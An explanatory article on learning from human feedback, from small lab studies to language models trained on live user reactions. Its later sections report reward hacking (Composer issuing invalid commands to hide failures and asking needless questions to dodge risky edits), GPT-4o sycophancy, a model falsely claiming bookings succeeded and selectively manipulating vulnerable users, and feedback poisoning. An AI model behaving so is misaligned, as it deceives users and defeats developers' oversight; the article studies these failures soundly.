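Experiments in which both the person and the agent learn are less common, and often small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of this research, lists studies with as few as 12 participants. In a recent experiment, described in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), a person and a machine repeatedly choose actions that together determine the size of a circle on a screen. The person tries to keep the circle small, while the machine runs an algorithm designed to reach the best outcome for the person. Participants recruited through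 Prolific played four versions, in which each side controlled either one or two numbers. Because the researchers set the person's goal, they can calculate the best outcome and check whether the pair reached it.

A physical task makes it easier to see what each side contributes. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues attached a tray with a ball and a small maze to a robot arm. The person tilted the tray along one axis and the agent along the other, so neither could get the ball into the hole alone. Seven people played 80 trials of up to 40 seconds. After each trial, the agent made 200 updates from a replay buffer that held only the last five trials, so it soon stopped training on the person's play as a beginner.

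The researchers then froze the agents, and each person played with their own agent and four trained by others, without knowing which was which. Three participants did consistently well with their own agents, two had middling results and two did badly. One of the last two did very well with someone else's agent, so lack of skill wasn't the main problem. In general, people did better with agents whose policies resembled their own agent's.

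This suggests the pairs had developed personal ways of playing, though seven people are too few to be sure. Success also rose during training, but no group played all 80 trials with a frozen agent, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the agent's updates and how much from the person's practice.

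## How reliable participants' input is

Any algorithm that learns from people relies on assumptions about how they behave. TAMER is based on the assumption that a score refers to something the agent has just done, and most simulated teachers are based on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more reward. Several groups have checked such assumptions by watching people train agents, and the participants often did not behave as assumed.

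### Hints, praise and encouragement

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, analysed how the 18 players of *Sophie's Kitchen* taught the virtual cook. The cook learned by Q-learning, which credits each reward to the latest action. Players could also click on an object while sending a reward, to show that the message was about that object. The instructions described all messages as feedback and said that players couldn't tell the cook what to do.

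Many players tried to use rewards to guide the cook's next action. Eight of them gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the cook had last used, and 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. The cook had done nothing useful with the empty object, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as hints to pick it up. Q-learning couldn't use the hints because it applied each reward to the cook's last action. If the cook had just put down the flour, a reward meant for the bowl reinforced putting down the flour.

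On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of their sessions, well before the cook was behaving correctly, so its progress can't fully explain the imbalance. Some players said in interviews that they thought the cook would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped punishing it because it didn't visibly react.

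Players of *Sophie's Kitchen* gave rewards at a rising rate over the first three quarters of training, though the researchers had expected feedback to decline as a session went on. The average was 0.77 rewards per action. In interviews, players said they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were helping. In several other studies, people gave less feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that such a decline could mean either that the agent had improved or that the trainers were tired. Players of *Sophie's Kitchen* could stop whenever they liked, so tired players may have ended the session instead of giving less feedback.

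All of this comes from one game and a small group, and a software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the results cover only 13 people. Still, the finding about hints led Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a companion paper with the same main title, to modify the cook to accept guidance about its next action. A second study with players then found significant improvements on several measures of learning. People can also be given a separate way to encourage the agent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite an experiment in which people who had a button for this used the scoring button less to motivate the agent.

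### Scores that depend on the agent's past

In the virtual-dog experiment behind COACH, the three groups scored the same step, the start of a detour, differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Scores also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points on a scale from −50 to 50. In the group that had seen bad behaviour, the median was 24, far above the average of 9.8, so most people praised the step and a minority punished it severely.

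MacGlashan and colleagues don't give the number of participants in their description of the experiment. The averages, spreads and test results they report are consistent with roughly 15 to 20 people in each group. That was enough to show that the group that had seen bad behaviour differed from the other two.

The results fit COACH's own theory less well. COACH treats a score as an estimate of the advantage, which is about zero for an action the agent always takes. Participants who had already watched the dog take the detour twice should have given it about zero, but they gave it −18.3. Those who had seen the best route should have given the lowest score, but they gave −10.8. The difference between these two groups wasn't significant. Participants knew that a better route existed, and may have been annoyed that the dog kept ignoring their punishments. The experiment is good evidence that people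 judge an action by the agent's history, but weaker evidence that their scores match the advantage function.

### Fifty trainers and six cognitive tests

If people differ this much in how they score, some may also be better trainers than others. Zhang and colleagues looked for such differences in a benchmark study of 50 people on the CREW platform. Each participant spent 10 minutes on cognitive tests and about 30 minutes training agents with a version of Deep TAMER. They trained one agent for 5 minutes in Bowling and one agent each in Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek for 10 minutes per agent.

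The six tests measured how well people could:

- line up a ball with a target by eye
- click quickly when the screen changed colour
- predict where a moving ball would be one second later
- spot the shape that couldn't be rotated to match another
- find the piece that fitted a target piece
- recognise a maze from a video of someone moving through it

Agents trained by the 15 people with the highest test scores beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 10 points in Bowling and learned faster in Find Treasure. Even these agents had no advantage in Hide-and-Seek, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that Deep TAMER has difficulty with more complex tasks.

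Performance in Find Treasure correlated significantly with predicting the ball, rotating shapes and fitting pieces, and with the combined test score ($p < 0.01$). These skills plausibly help in judging how an agent searches a maze. The evidence on reaction time is unclear, because the researchers describe its correlation with performance in Hide-and-Seek as significant in the text, but in a figure caption they count only the Find Treasure correlations as significant among the individual games. They left the maze test out of the analysis because almost everyone did equally well on it.

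The remaining five tests and the combined score, each compared with three games and their total, make 24 correlations. If none of these relationships were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one correlation with $p < 0.05$ would be

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71$$

The comparisons overlap, so the true chance differs somewhat, but a single significant result among them is weak evidence. The group of results in Find Treasure is more convincing. Even so, with 50 people, a correlation that just reaches $p = 0.01$ is about 0.36, which accounts for only 13% of the variation between trainers.

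Each participant also trained only one agent per game. Agents trained by the same algorithm perform differently from run to run even without human input, so a good result could come from a skilled trainer or a lucky run. To separate the two, each participant would have to train several agents for the same game.

Selecting the top 15 by their test scores is fairer than selecting by their agents' results, but the paper gives no reason for choosing 15 rather than 10 or 25. People who concentrate on a dull test probably also concentrate on scoring an agent, so the tests may partly measure effort. A lab that wants to use the tests to choose trainers should first check that the scores predict performance in a new group. Zhang and colleagues don't draw a general conclusion from the analysis.

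The GUIDE study gave the same tests, also to 50 people, and again found the strongest links with rotating shapes and fitting pieces. It isn't clear whether the two studies had different participants, so this may not be independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation coefficient of 7.522 in the GUIDE paper, which must be a mistake because these coefficients can't exceed 1. Their $p$-value of 0.001 would correspond to a coefficient of about 0.45 if all 50 people were included.

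### Simulated teachers

Simulated teachers let researchers check what an agent has learned, and they also save a lot of time. Testing two algorithms on four tasks with six kinds of teacher, ten times each, takes 480 runs. If each run needed 2,000 comparisons, a person making one every four seconds would take more than 1,000 hours to answer them all, while a program would answer instantly.

To the usual perfect teacher, *B-Pref* adds five imperfect ones. Most of them are based on a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

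$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\right)}$$

Here $H$ is the length of each clip, and $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the true rewards at step $t$. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability that it chooses the clip with more reward approaches 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, later steps count for more. The last column of the table shows what each teacher does when one clip's rewards add up to 2 and the other's add up to 1.

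| Teacher | How it differs from a perfect one | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | It doesn't | Always the first clip |
| Stoc | Chooses by the formula with $\beta = 1$ | The first clip 73% of the time |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers | The first clip 90% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips have too little reward | The first clip, or no answer if both totals are below the threshold |
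| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close | The first clip, or a tie if a gap of 1 is below the threshold |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$ | Depends on when the rewards came |

For the Myopic teacher, the first step of a 25-step clip counts for only 8% as much as the last.

Wrong answers often hurt learning the most. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method described earlier handled ties and skipped questions fairly well, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On a difficult walking task, agents learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from the perfect one. A perfect teacher has to prefer one clip even when the two are almost identical, which probably makes the reward model exaggerate tiny differences.

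*B-Pref* tested one flaw at a time and acknowledges that no single flaw may match real human behaviour. All six simulated teachers keep the same standards and error rate from the first answer to the last. None of them gets tired, gives hints or expects more of the agent as it improves. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts *B-Pref*'s five flaws to simulated users who rate one clip at a time.

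The most careful comparison with people tested policy shaping, which treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about the best action. Cederborg and colleagues showed 26 volunteers recorded games of Pac-Man and asked them to mark good and bad moves. A simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy marked the same moves. The researchers then trained agents with each set of marks and averaged their scores over 1,000 games:

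| Source of the marks | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| 26 people | 462 | 413 |

People did better because they approved of any sensible way to win, whereas the simulated teacher marked moves as bad when they differed from its own strategy. The comparison is fair because everyone judged the same recorded moves, but it doesn't show how people would have reacted to an agent that learned from them.

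Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward-learning method worked about equally well with human and simulated teachers when an agent had to swing up and balance a pole. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with people. The gap was much larger on one walking dataset, where the score was 108.1 with the simulated teacher and 90.8 with people.

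In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with less true reward because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed each clip's total reward. A perfect simulated teacher would always have chosen the clip with more reward.

Even if algorithms score about the same on average with a simulated teacher as with people, their ranking may differ. The ranking would stay the same if replacing the simulated teacher with people lowered every algorithm's score by 5%, but it could change if one algorithm's score fell much more than another's. In the Q-OIL experiments, six algorithms ranked in a different order with unrealistic models of when operators take over than with people. Zhang and colleagues recommend using simulated feedback only to find programming errors.

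### How many participants a study needs

Suppose a lab wants to compare two training methods. The success rates of agents trained by different people have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one method is really 10 points better. The effect size $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation, or 0.5 here. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the lab needs about

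$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.25} \approx 63$$

people for each method, or 126 in all. With 10 people per method, it would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time. Even then, it would exaggerate the benefit, because a difference between such small groups is significant only if it is at least about 19 points.

Many studies are smaller than that. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier work on live feedback had fewer than 10 participants, often including the designers. The comparison of two credit windows for Deep TAMER had groups of nine and eight people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes its ten experts as too few to claim a significant difference in the number of mistakes.

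A study needs fewer people if each one tries both methods, because a good trainer is likely to do well with both. If the two results from each person correlate at 0.7, about 20 people are enough in the example. But participants get better with practice, or tired. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared robot movements chosen by three methods. The researchers randomised the order, limited the study to three methods to avoid fatigue, and asked for only six comparisons per task.

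Repeating the computer's part of an experiment doesn't replace recruiting more people. Cederborg and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of their 26 participants' marks and calculated the margin of error from all 780 results, which gave ±1.1 points on the first board. This calculation treats 30 results from the same person as if they came from 30 people. If all the variation came from differences between participants, the margins would be about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second. People would still be ahead of the simulated teacher on both, so the conclusion holds, but a smaller advantage might have fallen within the margin of error.

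### Instructions, pay and recruitment

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the algorithm. Participants in the Pac-Man study were silent for about 30% of the moves, so the researchers tested the effect of telling them how silence would be interpreted. They told 13 people that silence would count as approval, and the agents' average score on the second board fell from 413 to 371, no better than with the simulated teacher. They told the other 13 that it would count as criticism, which left the score at 410. Both groups had already marked the same games under neutral instructions, so practice or fatigue can't easily explain why only one group got worse.

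Agents trained on the neutral instructions did better when the program treated silence as approval. But most of the recorded moves were reasonable, so this rule might fail with an agent that is still moving at random.

Instructions also limit what a study can show about people's natural behaviour. The CREW video told participants to click the positive and negative buttons constantly, so their rate of feedback partly reflects the instructions and can't show how much feedback people would give unprompted.

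Studies pay participants differently, which could affect their effort. Players of *Sophie's Kitchen* earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake the agent could bake alone, which gave them a reason to continue until it had learned. CREW paid everyone $20 for a session of about 40 minutes, and the Pac-Man participants were volunteers. A bonus tied to the agent's performance may encourage more careful feedback, but it can also make training look easier than it would be for an unpaid user at home.

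Crowd workers are quick to recruit and more varied than people on a university campus, but researchers can't see whether they are paying attention. Laboratory participants are easier to supervise and often more alike. The 25 participants in the *CRED* study were aged 20 to 39, and 18 were men. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of robot training in which non-roboticists taught differently from roboticists, which changed how well some algorithms worked. They recommend recruiting people who differ in age, education and experience with video games.

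Researchers should decide whom to exclude before they see the results. Removing people who left the page or never pressed a key is reasonable, but a researcher who chooses the rule afterwards may unintentionally remove the people who trained the worst agents. Studies at universities usually also need approval from an ethics committee, which the CREW and *CRED* studies had. For live training, the committee might ask how long people must concentrate and whether they can stop without losing their pay.

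Testing a method on its own authors avoids most of this work and is a sensible way to find out whether the method can work at all. The developers of PEBBLE and COACH both did this. COACH's trainer deliberately reduced praise for behaviour the robot had already learned, gave larger rewards for bigger improvements, and taught the robot to follow a ball so that the ball could lead it to another object. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to benefit from these strategies, which someone who has never heard of the algorithm may not use.

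### Showing participants more about the agent

People judge an agent partly by what they believe about it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a trainer would have to see the agent's policy to score exactly by the advantage. People instead guess at the policy from the agent's behaviour, and random exploration can mislead them. If the maze agent makes a random move one time in ten, a participant may think it less capable than it is and keep praising moves it has already learned. Marking the random moves on the screen could prevent this.

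Descriptions probably influence people too. Before the dog experiment, the researchers told participants that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the label rather than the attempts they watched.

Retzlaff and colleagues argue that trainers should be able to see the agent's current policy, its uncertainty and the effect of their own guidance. Thomaz and Breazeal likewise proposed that the learner in *Sophie's Kitchen* should reveal more about its internal state. In follow-up experiments with modified versions of the game, such transparency significantly changed how people taught, and helped the agent learn.

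An uncertainty display could direct people's attention to the junctions where the maze agent most needs advice, but it could also make them ignore the others, including those where the agent is confident and wrong. Other displays might replace the participant's opinion. In *Residual Reward Models*, the screen showed reward totals to help volunteers decide between similar clips, but anyone who relied on the totals was repeating the known reward back to the program.

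Researchers could measure such effects by showing the display to a random half of the participants while the agent behaves identically for everyone, as the virtual dog did in its final attempt. If the two groups scored the same moves differently, the display would be the likely cause. The researchers would still have to train agents on both sets of scores to find out whether the display had improved the scoring.

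## Language models trained on live use

Participants in most of the experiments so far knew they were training an agent. A programmer who deletes a coding assistant's suggestion is only trying to work, but the company that runs the assistant can use the deletion for training too.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be trained in the usual loop with few changes. It observes the conversation so far, and its action is a reply, an edit to a file or a command. The user accepts the result, changes it, complains or carries on. A program converts this reaction into a reward, the learning algorithm updates the model, and the company releases the new version to users, whose reactions are used in the next update.

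Hired labellers usually choose between two replies to the same request. Users see a single reply and mostly don't comment on it, so their reactions rarely supply the pairs that the Bradley-Terry formula needs. But users know what they wanted, which labellers have to guess.

### Weekly updates from paid workers

The AI company Anthropic ran an early version of this loop with paid workers in place of users. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. For about five weeks, the researchers trained a new reward model and policy roughly once a week and gave the workers the new version to talk to. This produced 22,000 comparisons. The researchers kept several versions in use at once because this kind of training makes a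 model's replies less varied.

The reward model was least reliable about very good replies because it had seen few of them, and the fresh comparisons were meant to provide more. To test whether this helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from the original model. The other came in equal parts from the original model, a system that picked the best of several replies, and the weekly versions. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Comparing better replies therefore helped, but the test can't separate the effect of weekly updates from that of picking the best reply.

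Even paid comparisons were noisy. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Shorter intervals between rounds should help more, but each round requires training new models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes this trade-off and avoids it by adjusting the existing reward model and policy as new choices arrive.

### When acceptance is the reward

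Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates a model from ordinary users' reactions several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified rule:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.75 & \text{if the user accepts the suggestion}\\ -0.25 & \text{if the user rejects it}\\ 0 & \text{if the model shows nothing}\end{cases}$$

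If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing a suggestion gives an average reward of $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25% and staying silent otherwise.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient. The update has the same form as COACH's but uses this reward in place of the trainer's score. The method is on-policy, so every update makes the earlier reactions out of date. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next step.

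The choice of reward matters a great deal here. Suppose a programmer pauses 1,000 times. The programmer would accept a suggestion 90% of the time in 200 easy cases, 50% in 300 moderate cases, and 10% in 500 hard cases.

| When the model makes a suggestion | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward under the rule above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 380 | 38% | 130 |
| In easy and moderate cases | 500 | 330 | 66% | 205 |
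| Only in easy cases | 200 | 180 | 90% | 130 |

Rewarding the acceptance rate would teach the model to make suggestions only in easy cases, and the programmer would lose more than half of the useful suggestions. If the reward were the number of acceptances, the model would make a suggestion at every pause and interrupt the programmer 620 times without benefit. The simplified rule favours making suggestions more often than the first reward would and less often than the second.

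Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and benefited from having fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Acceptance has other weaknesses as a reward. Under the simplified rule, a closing bracket that 98% of users accept has an expected reward of 0.73, while a ten-line function that 40% accept has an expected reward of only 0.15. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion. But a faulty function still counts as accepted even if the programmer later spends hours looking for the bug.

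RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* provides an open-source version of this loop. Its last step compares the new model's acceptance rate with the old one's and recommends deployment if the rate has risen. In the example, a model that stays silent in all but the easy cases would pass that test.

### An agent that learned to avoid blame

Cursor's Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. Most of its training takes place before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor adds live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

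Each round of live training uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions and takes about five hours. Users usually react to an edit within an hour, so most of their reactions arrive in time for the next round. Cursor tests each new version before release to check that it hasn't become worse at coding.

In a randomised comparison with Composer 1.5, live training increased the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response time by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published no margins of error. The company has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

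Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted. Cursor solved this by treating invalid commands as bad examples.

The other problem, which was harder to spot, was that Composer could avoid risk by asking the user a question, because part of the reward depended on its edits. It began to ask for clarification when an edit might go wrong, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Tab's reward of zero for doing nothing keeps unwanted suggestions off the screen, but a similar loophole let Composer avoid difficult work.

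Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in live training but also easier to catch, because people who are trying to get something done will complain. This is true of broken commands and needless questions, but complaints offer less protection against tricks that users like.

### Learning from what users write

A written complaint contains more information than a rejection. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users asked for another attempt and gave feedback in 26.5% of their messages but expressed praise in only 1.25%, so a system that learned only from praise would miss most of the available information.

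Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had a model revise its own reply in response to the user's complaint. The revision is marked as better than the original reply, so the model can learn from the comparison without the user having to make it. Ten people later compared the original model with two trained versions. They preferred the version that used these revisions in 72.6% of cases, and the version that used a reward model based on each user's past conversations in 74.0%.

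Most of the improvement depended on discarding poor data. The revisions raised scores on a test based on real users' conversations by 2.5 points without a quality filter and by 23.4 points with one. The model also learned more from 1,268 users with a few conversations each than from the same amount of data from 10 users. These results all came from stored conversations. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they haven't tested one.

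*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for training language models on live use with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. A separate model reads the agent's action and what came next, such as the user's reply or an error message. It votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward.

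If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the separate model also writes a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and measures how it changes the probability of each token $v$:

$$\Delta_v = \text{clip}\big(\log \pi(v\,|\,s,\text{hint}) - \log \pi(v\,|\,s),\; -C,\; C\big)$$

The agent might be 40% likely to begin with "check" with the hint and 10% likely without it. The difference in logarithms is about 1.39, which the system caps at 1 when $C = 1$. Training then makes that word more likely without the hint, so the user shouldn't have to repeat the correction. Meanwhile, the agent keeps answering requests, and the system starts a training step after every 16 samples.

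A language model played the users in the personal-agent experiments, although the abstract describes an agent that improves "simply by being used". The simulated users were a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Training counted as successful when the agent's first reply met the user's wishes in three sessions in a row.

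When all three users shared one model, this took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that store notes about the user and leave the model unchanged. When each user had a separate model, it took 15.0 sessions, and both note-taking systems took 15.1. For a single user, training the model was no faster than keeping notes. The advantage of sharing may depend on users wanting compatible things. These three gave the agent different kinds of work, so it never had to satisfy conflicting wishes about the same task.

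### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has tested simpler reactions on a much larger scale. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a user would add one. They then trained three chatbots, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each but varying the weight for hearts.

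| Weight for hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so a goodbye predicts a heart. When hearts had the highest weight in training, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The abstract reports a 28% increase in hearts, which is about 0.28 extra hearts per thousand replies and came with a considerable drop in helpfulness.

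The 9.7% result is also less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned users to chatbots at random but, as in the Pac-Man study, calculated the margin of error as if results from the same person were independent. The true margin is probably wider, and even the published one nearly includes no effect.

The heart predictor may be more useful as a test than as a reward. Across ten earlier chatbots that hadn't been trained to collect hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A company could use it to catch a less popular version before release.

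Meta relies less on users' reactions to train its role-playing characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found these reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so they based the main reward on comparisons by trained annotators. They tried five kinds of user signal and kept two, a thumbs-up and a further message within ten minutes, to help select training examples.

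Meta released eight versions between July 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how deeply. It isn't possible to tell how much the user signals contributed. Training a model on predictions of another message encourages the opposite habit from training it on predictions of a heart, because it favours replies that keep a conversation going. In an assistant, those could include wrong answers that the user has to correct.

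These systems differ most in how soon a user's reaction can affect the model:

| System | Main signal | Time between updates | Whose reactions tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Paid workers' choices | About a week | Paid workers |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Users |
| Cursor Composer | Reactions to the agent's work | About 5 hours | Users |
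| OpenClaw-RL | The next message or result | 16 samples | Simulated users |
| Meta, written feedback | Follow-up messages | Trained on stored conversations | Ten judges |
| Meta, hearts | Heart reactions | Trained on stored reactions | Users |
| Meta, characters | Annotators' comparisons | Several weeks | Users |

### Practising on simulated users

Developers can avoid waiting for users by having another language model simulate them. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight environments with simulated users. In one, the agent has to find out a traveller's preferences before booking a trip, and in another it has to guess what the user is thinking of. A language model writes the user's replies, but fixed rules decide most of the rewards.

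The researchers scored each conversation either by its total reward or by its discounted return, which favours agents that make progress in fewer turns. How they scored a whole conversation mattered more than how they divided the reward among its turns. The agents sometimes did better with real users than with simulated ones, because real users volunteered helpful guidance.

Results still depend heavily on which model plays the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested an agent trained with UserRL against newer models. In one environment, the agent scored 45.2 with GPT-5.6 as the user and 8.7 with Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a game about persuasion, which produced scores of zero unrelated to the agent's ability. When such scores rise, developers can't be sure that real users would notice any improvement.

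### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

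OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and also mentions changes to memory and fresher data, so the ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI didn't show that they were the only cause.

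How the checks failed is better documented. Scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

Those results were poor evidence on this point because OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become part of the reward. If flattery raises the ratings, it raises both the reward in training and the score in the trial. The gripper that only appeared to hold an object misled its judges in a similar way.

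In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and could block a release over a model's behaviour even when the metrics were good. These measures address the failure directly, but long-term satisfaction is harder to use as a reward. It can only be measured weeks later, and Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether a user comes back are much harder to predict from a single reply.

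### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The algorithm learns from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need pairs of responses to compare.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

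The most worrying result came when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from what they had said about themselves, and it behaved properly with everyone else. A large majority of sensible users offers little protection once the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 98 users in 100 give good advice a thumbs-up and harmful encouragement a thumbs-down, while the other two do the reverse. If a thumbs-up is worth one point and a thumbs-down minus one, giving everyone good advice earns 96 points, encouraging everyone earns −96, and encouraging only the two earns 100.

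Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, but in some cases the model's scores on standard safety tests improved, so it looked safer than it was.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

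Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. The experiments show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. The 2% result makes that number less important, since even a small group can be enough to produce the effect.

### Consent, privacy and poisoned feedback

Participants in a laboratory study normally sign a consent form. Users of a commercial product supply training data through their everyday work, and Cursor's two posts about live training don't mention consent or a way to opt out.

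Nie and colleagues apply strict privacy and safety filters before they select conversations for training. Jin and colleagues summarise each user's past conversations in a written profile, so their method relies partly on personal information. They leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future research. OpenClaw-RL protects the connection to its server with confidential keys, but the conversations still leave the user's computer. If several people share a model, one person's corrections can change the replies that others get.

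Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. Filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe replies had helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues kept hostile examples in the data for their heart predictor and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. Safety scores still fell somewhat as the weight given to hearts increased.

Rare signals may be especially easy to distort. Their data contained 100,000 hearts, so an organised group that got 1,000 of its own into the set would supply 1% of the positive examples. In OpenClaw-RL, where a training step uses 16 samples, a single user could supply the whole batch. Cursor's much larger batches dilute any one person's influence, but this offers less protection if the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users. Williams and colleagues warn that people could deliberately use feedback to train a model to behave harmfully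 only with users who fit their own profile.
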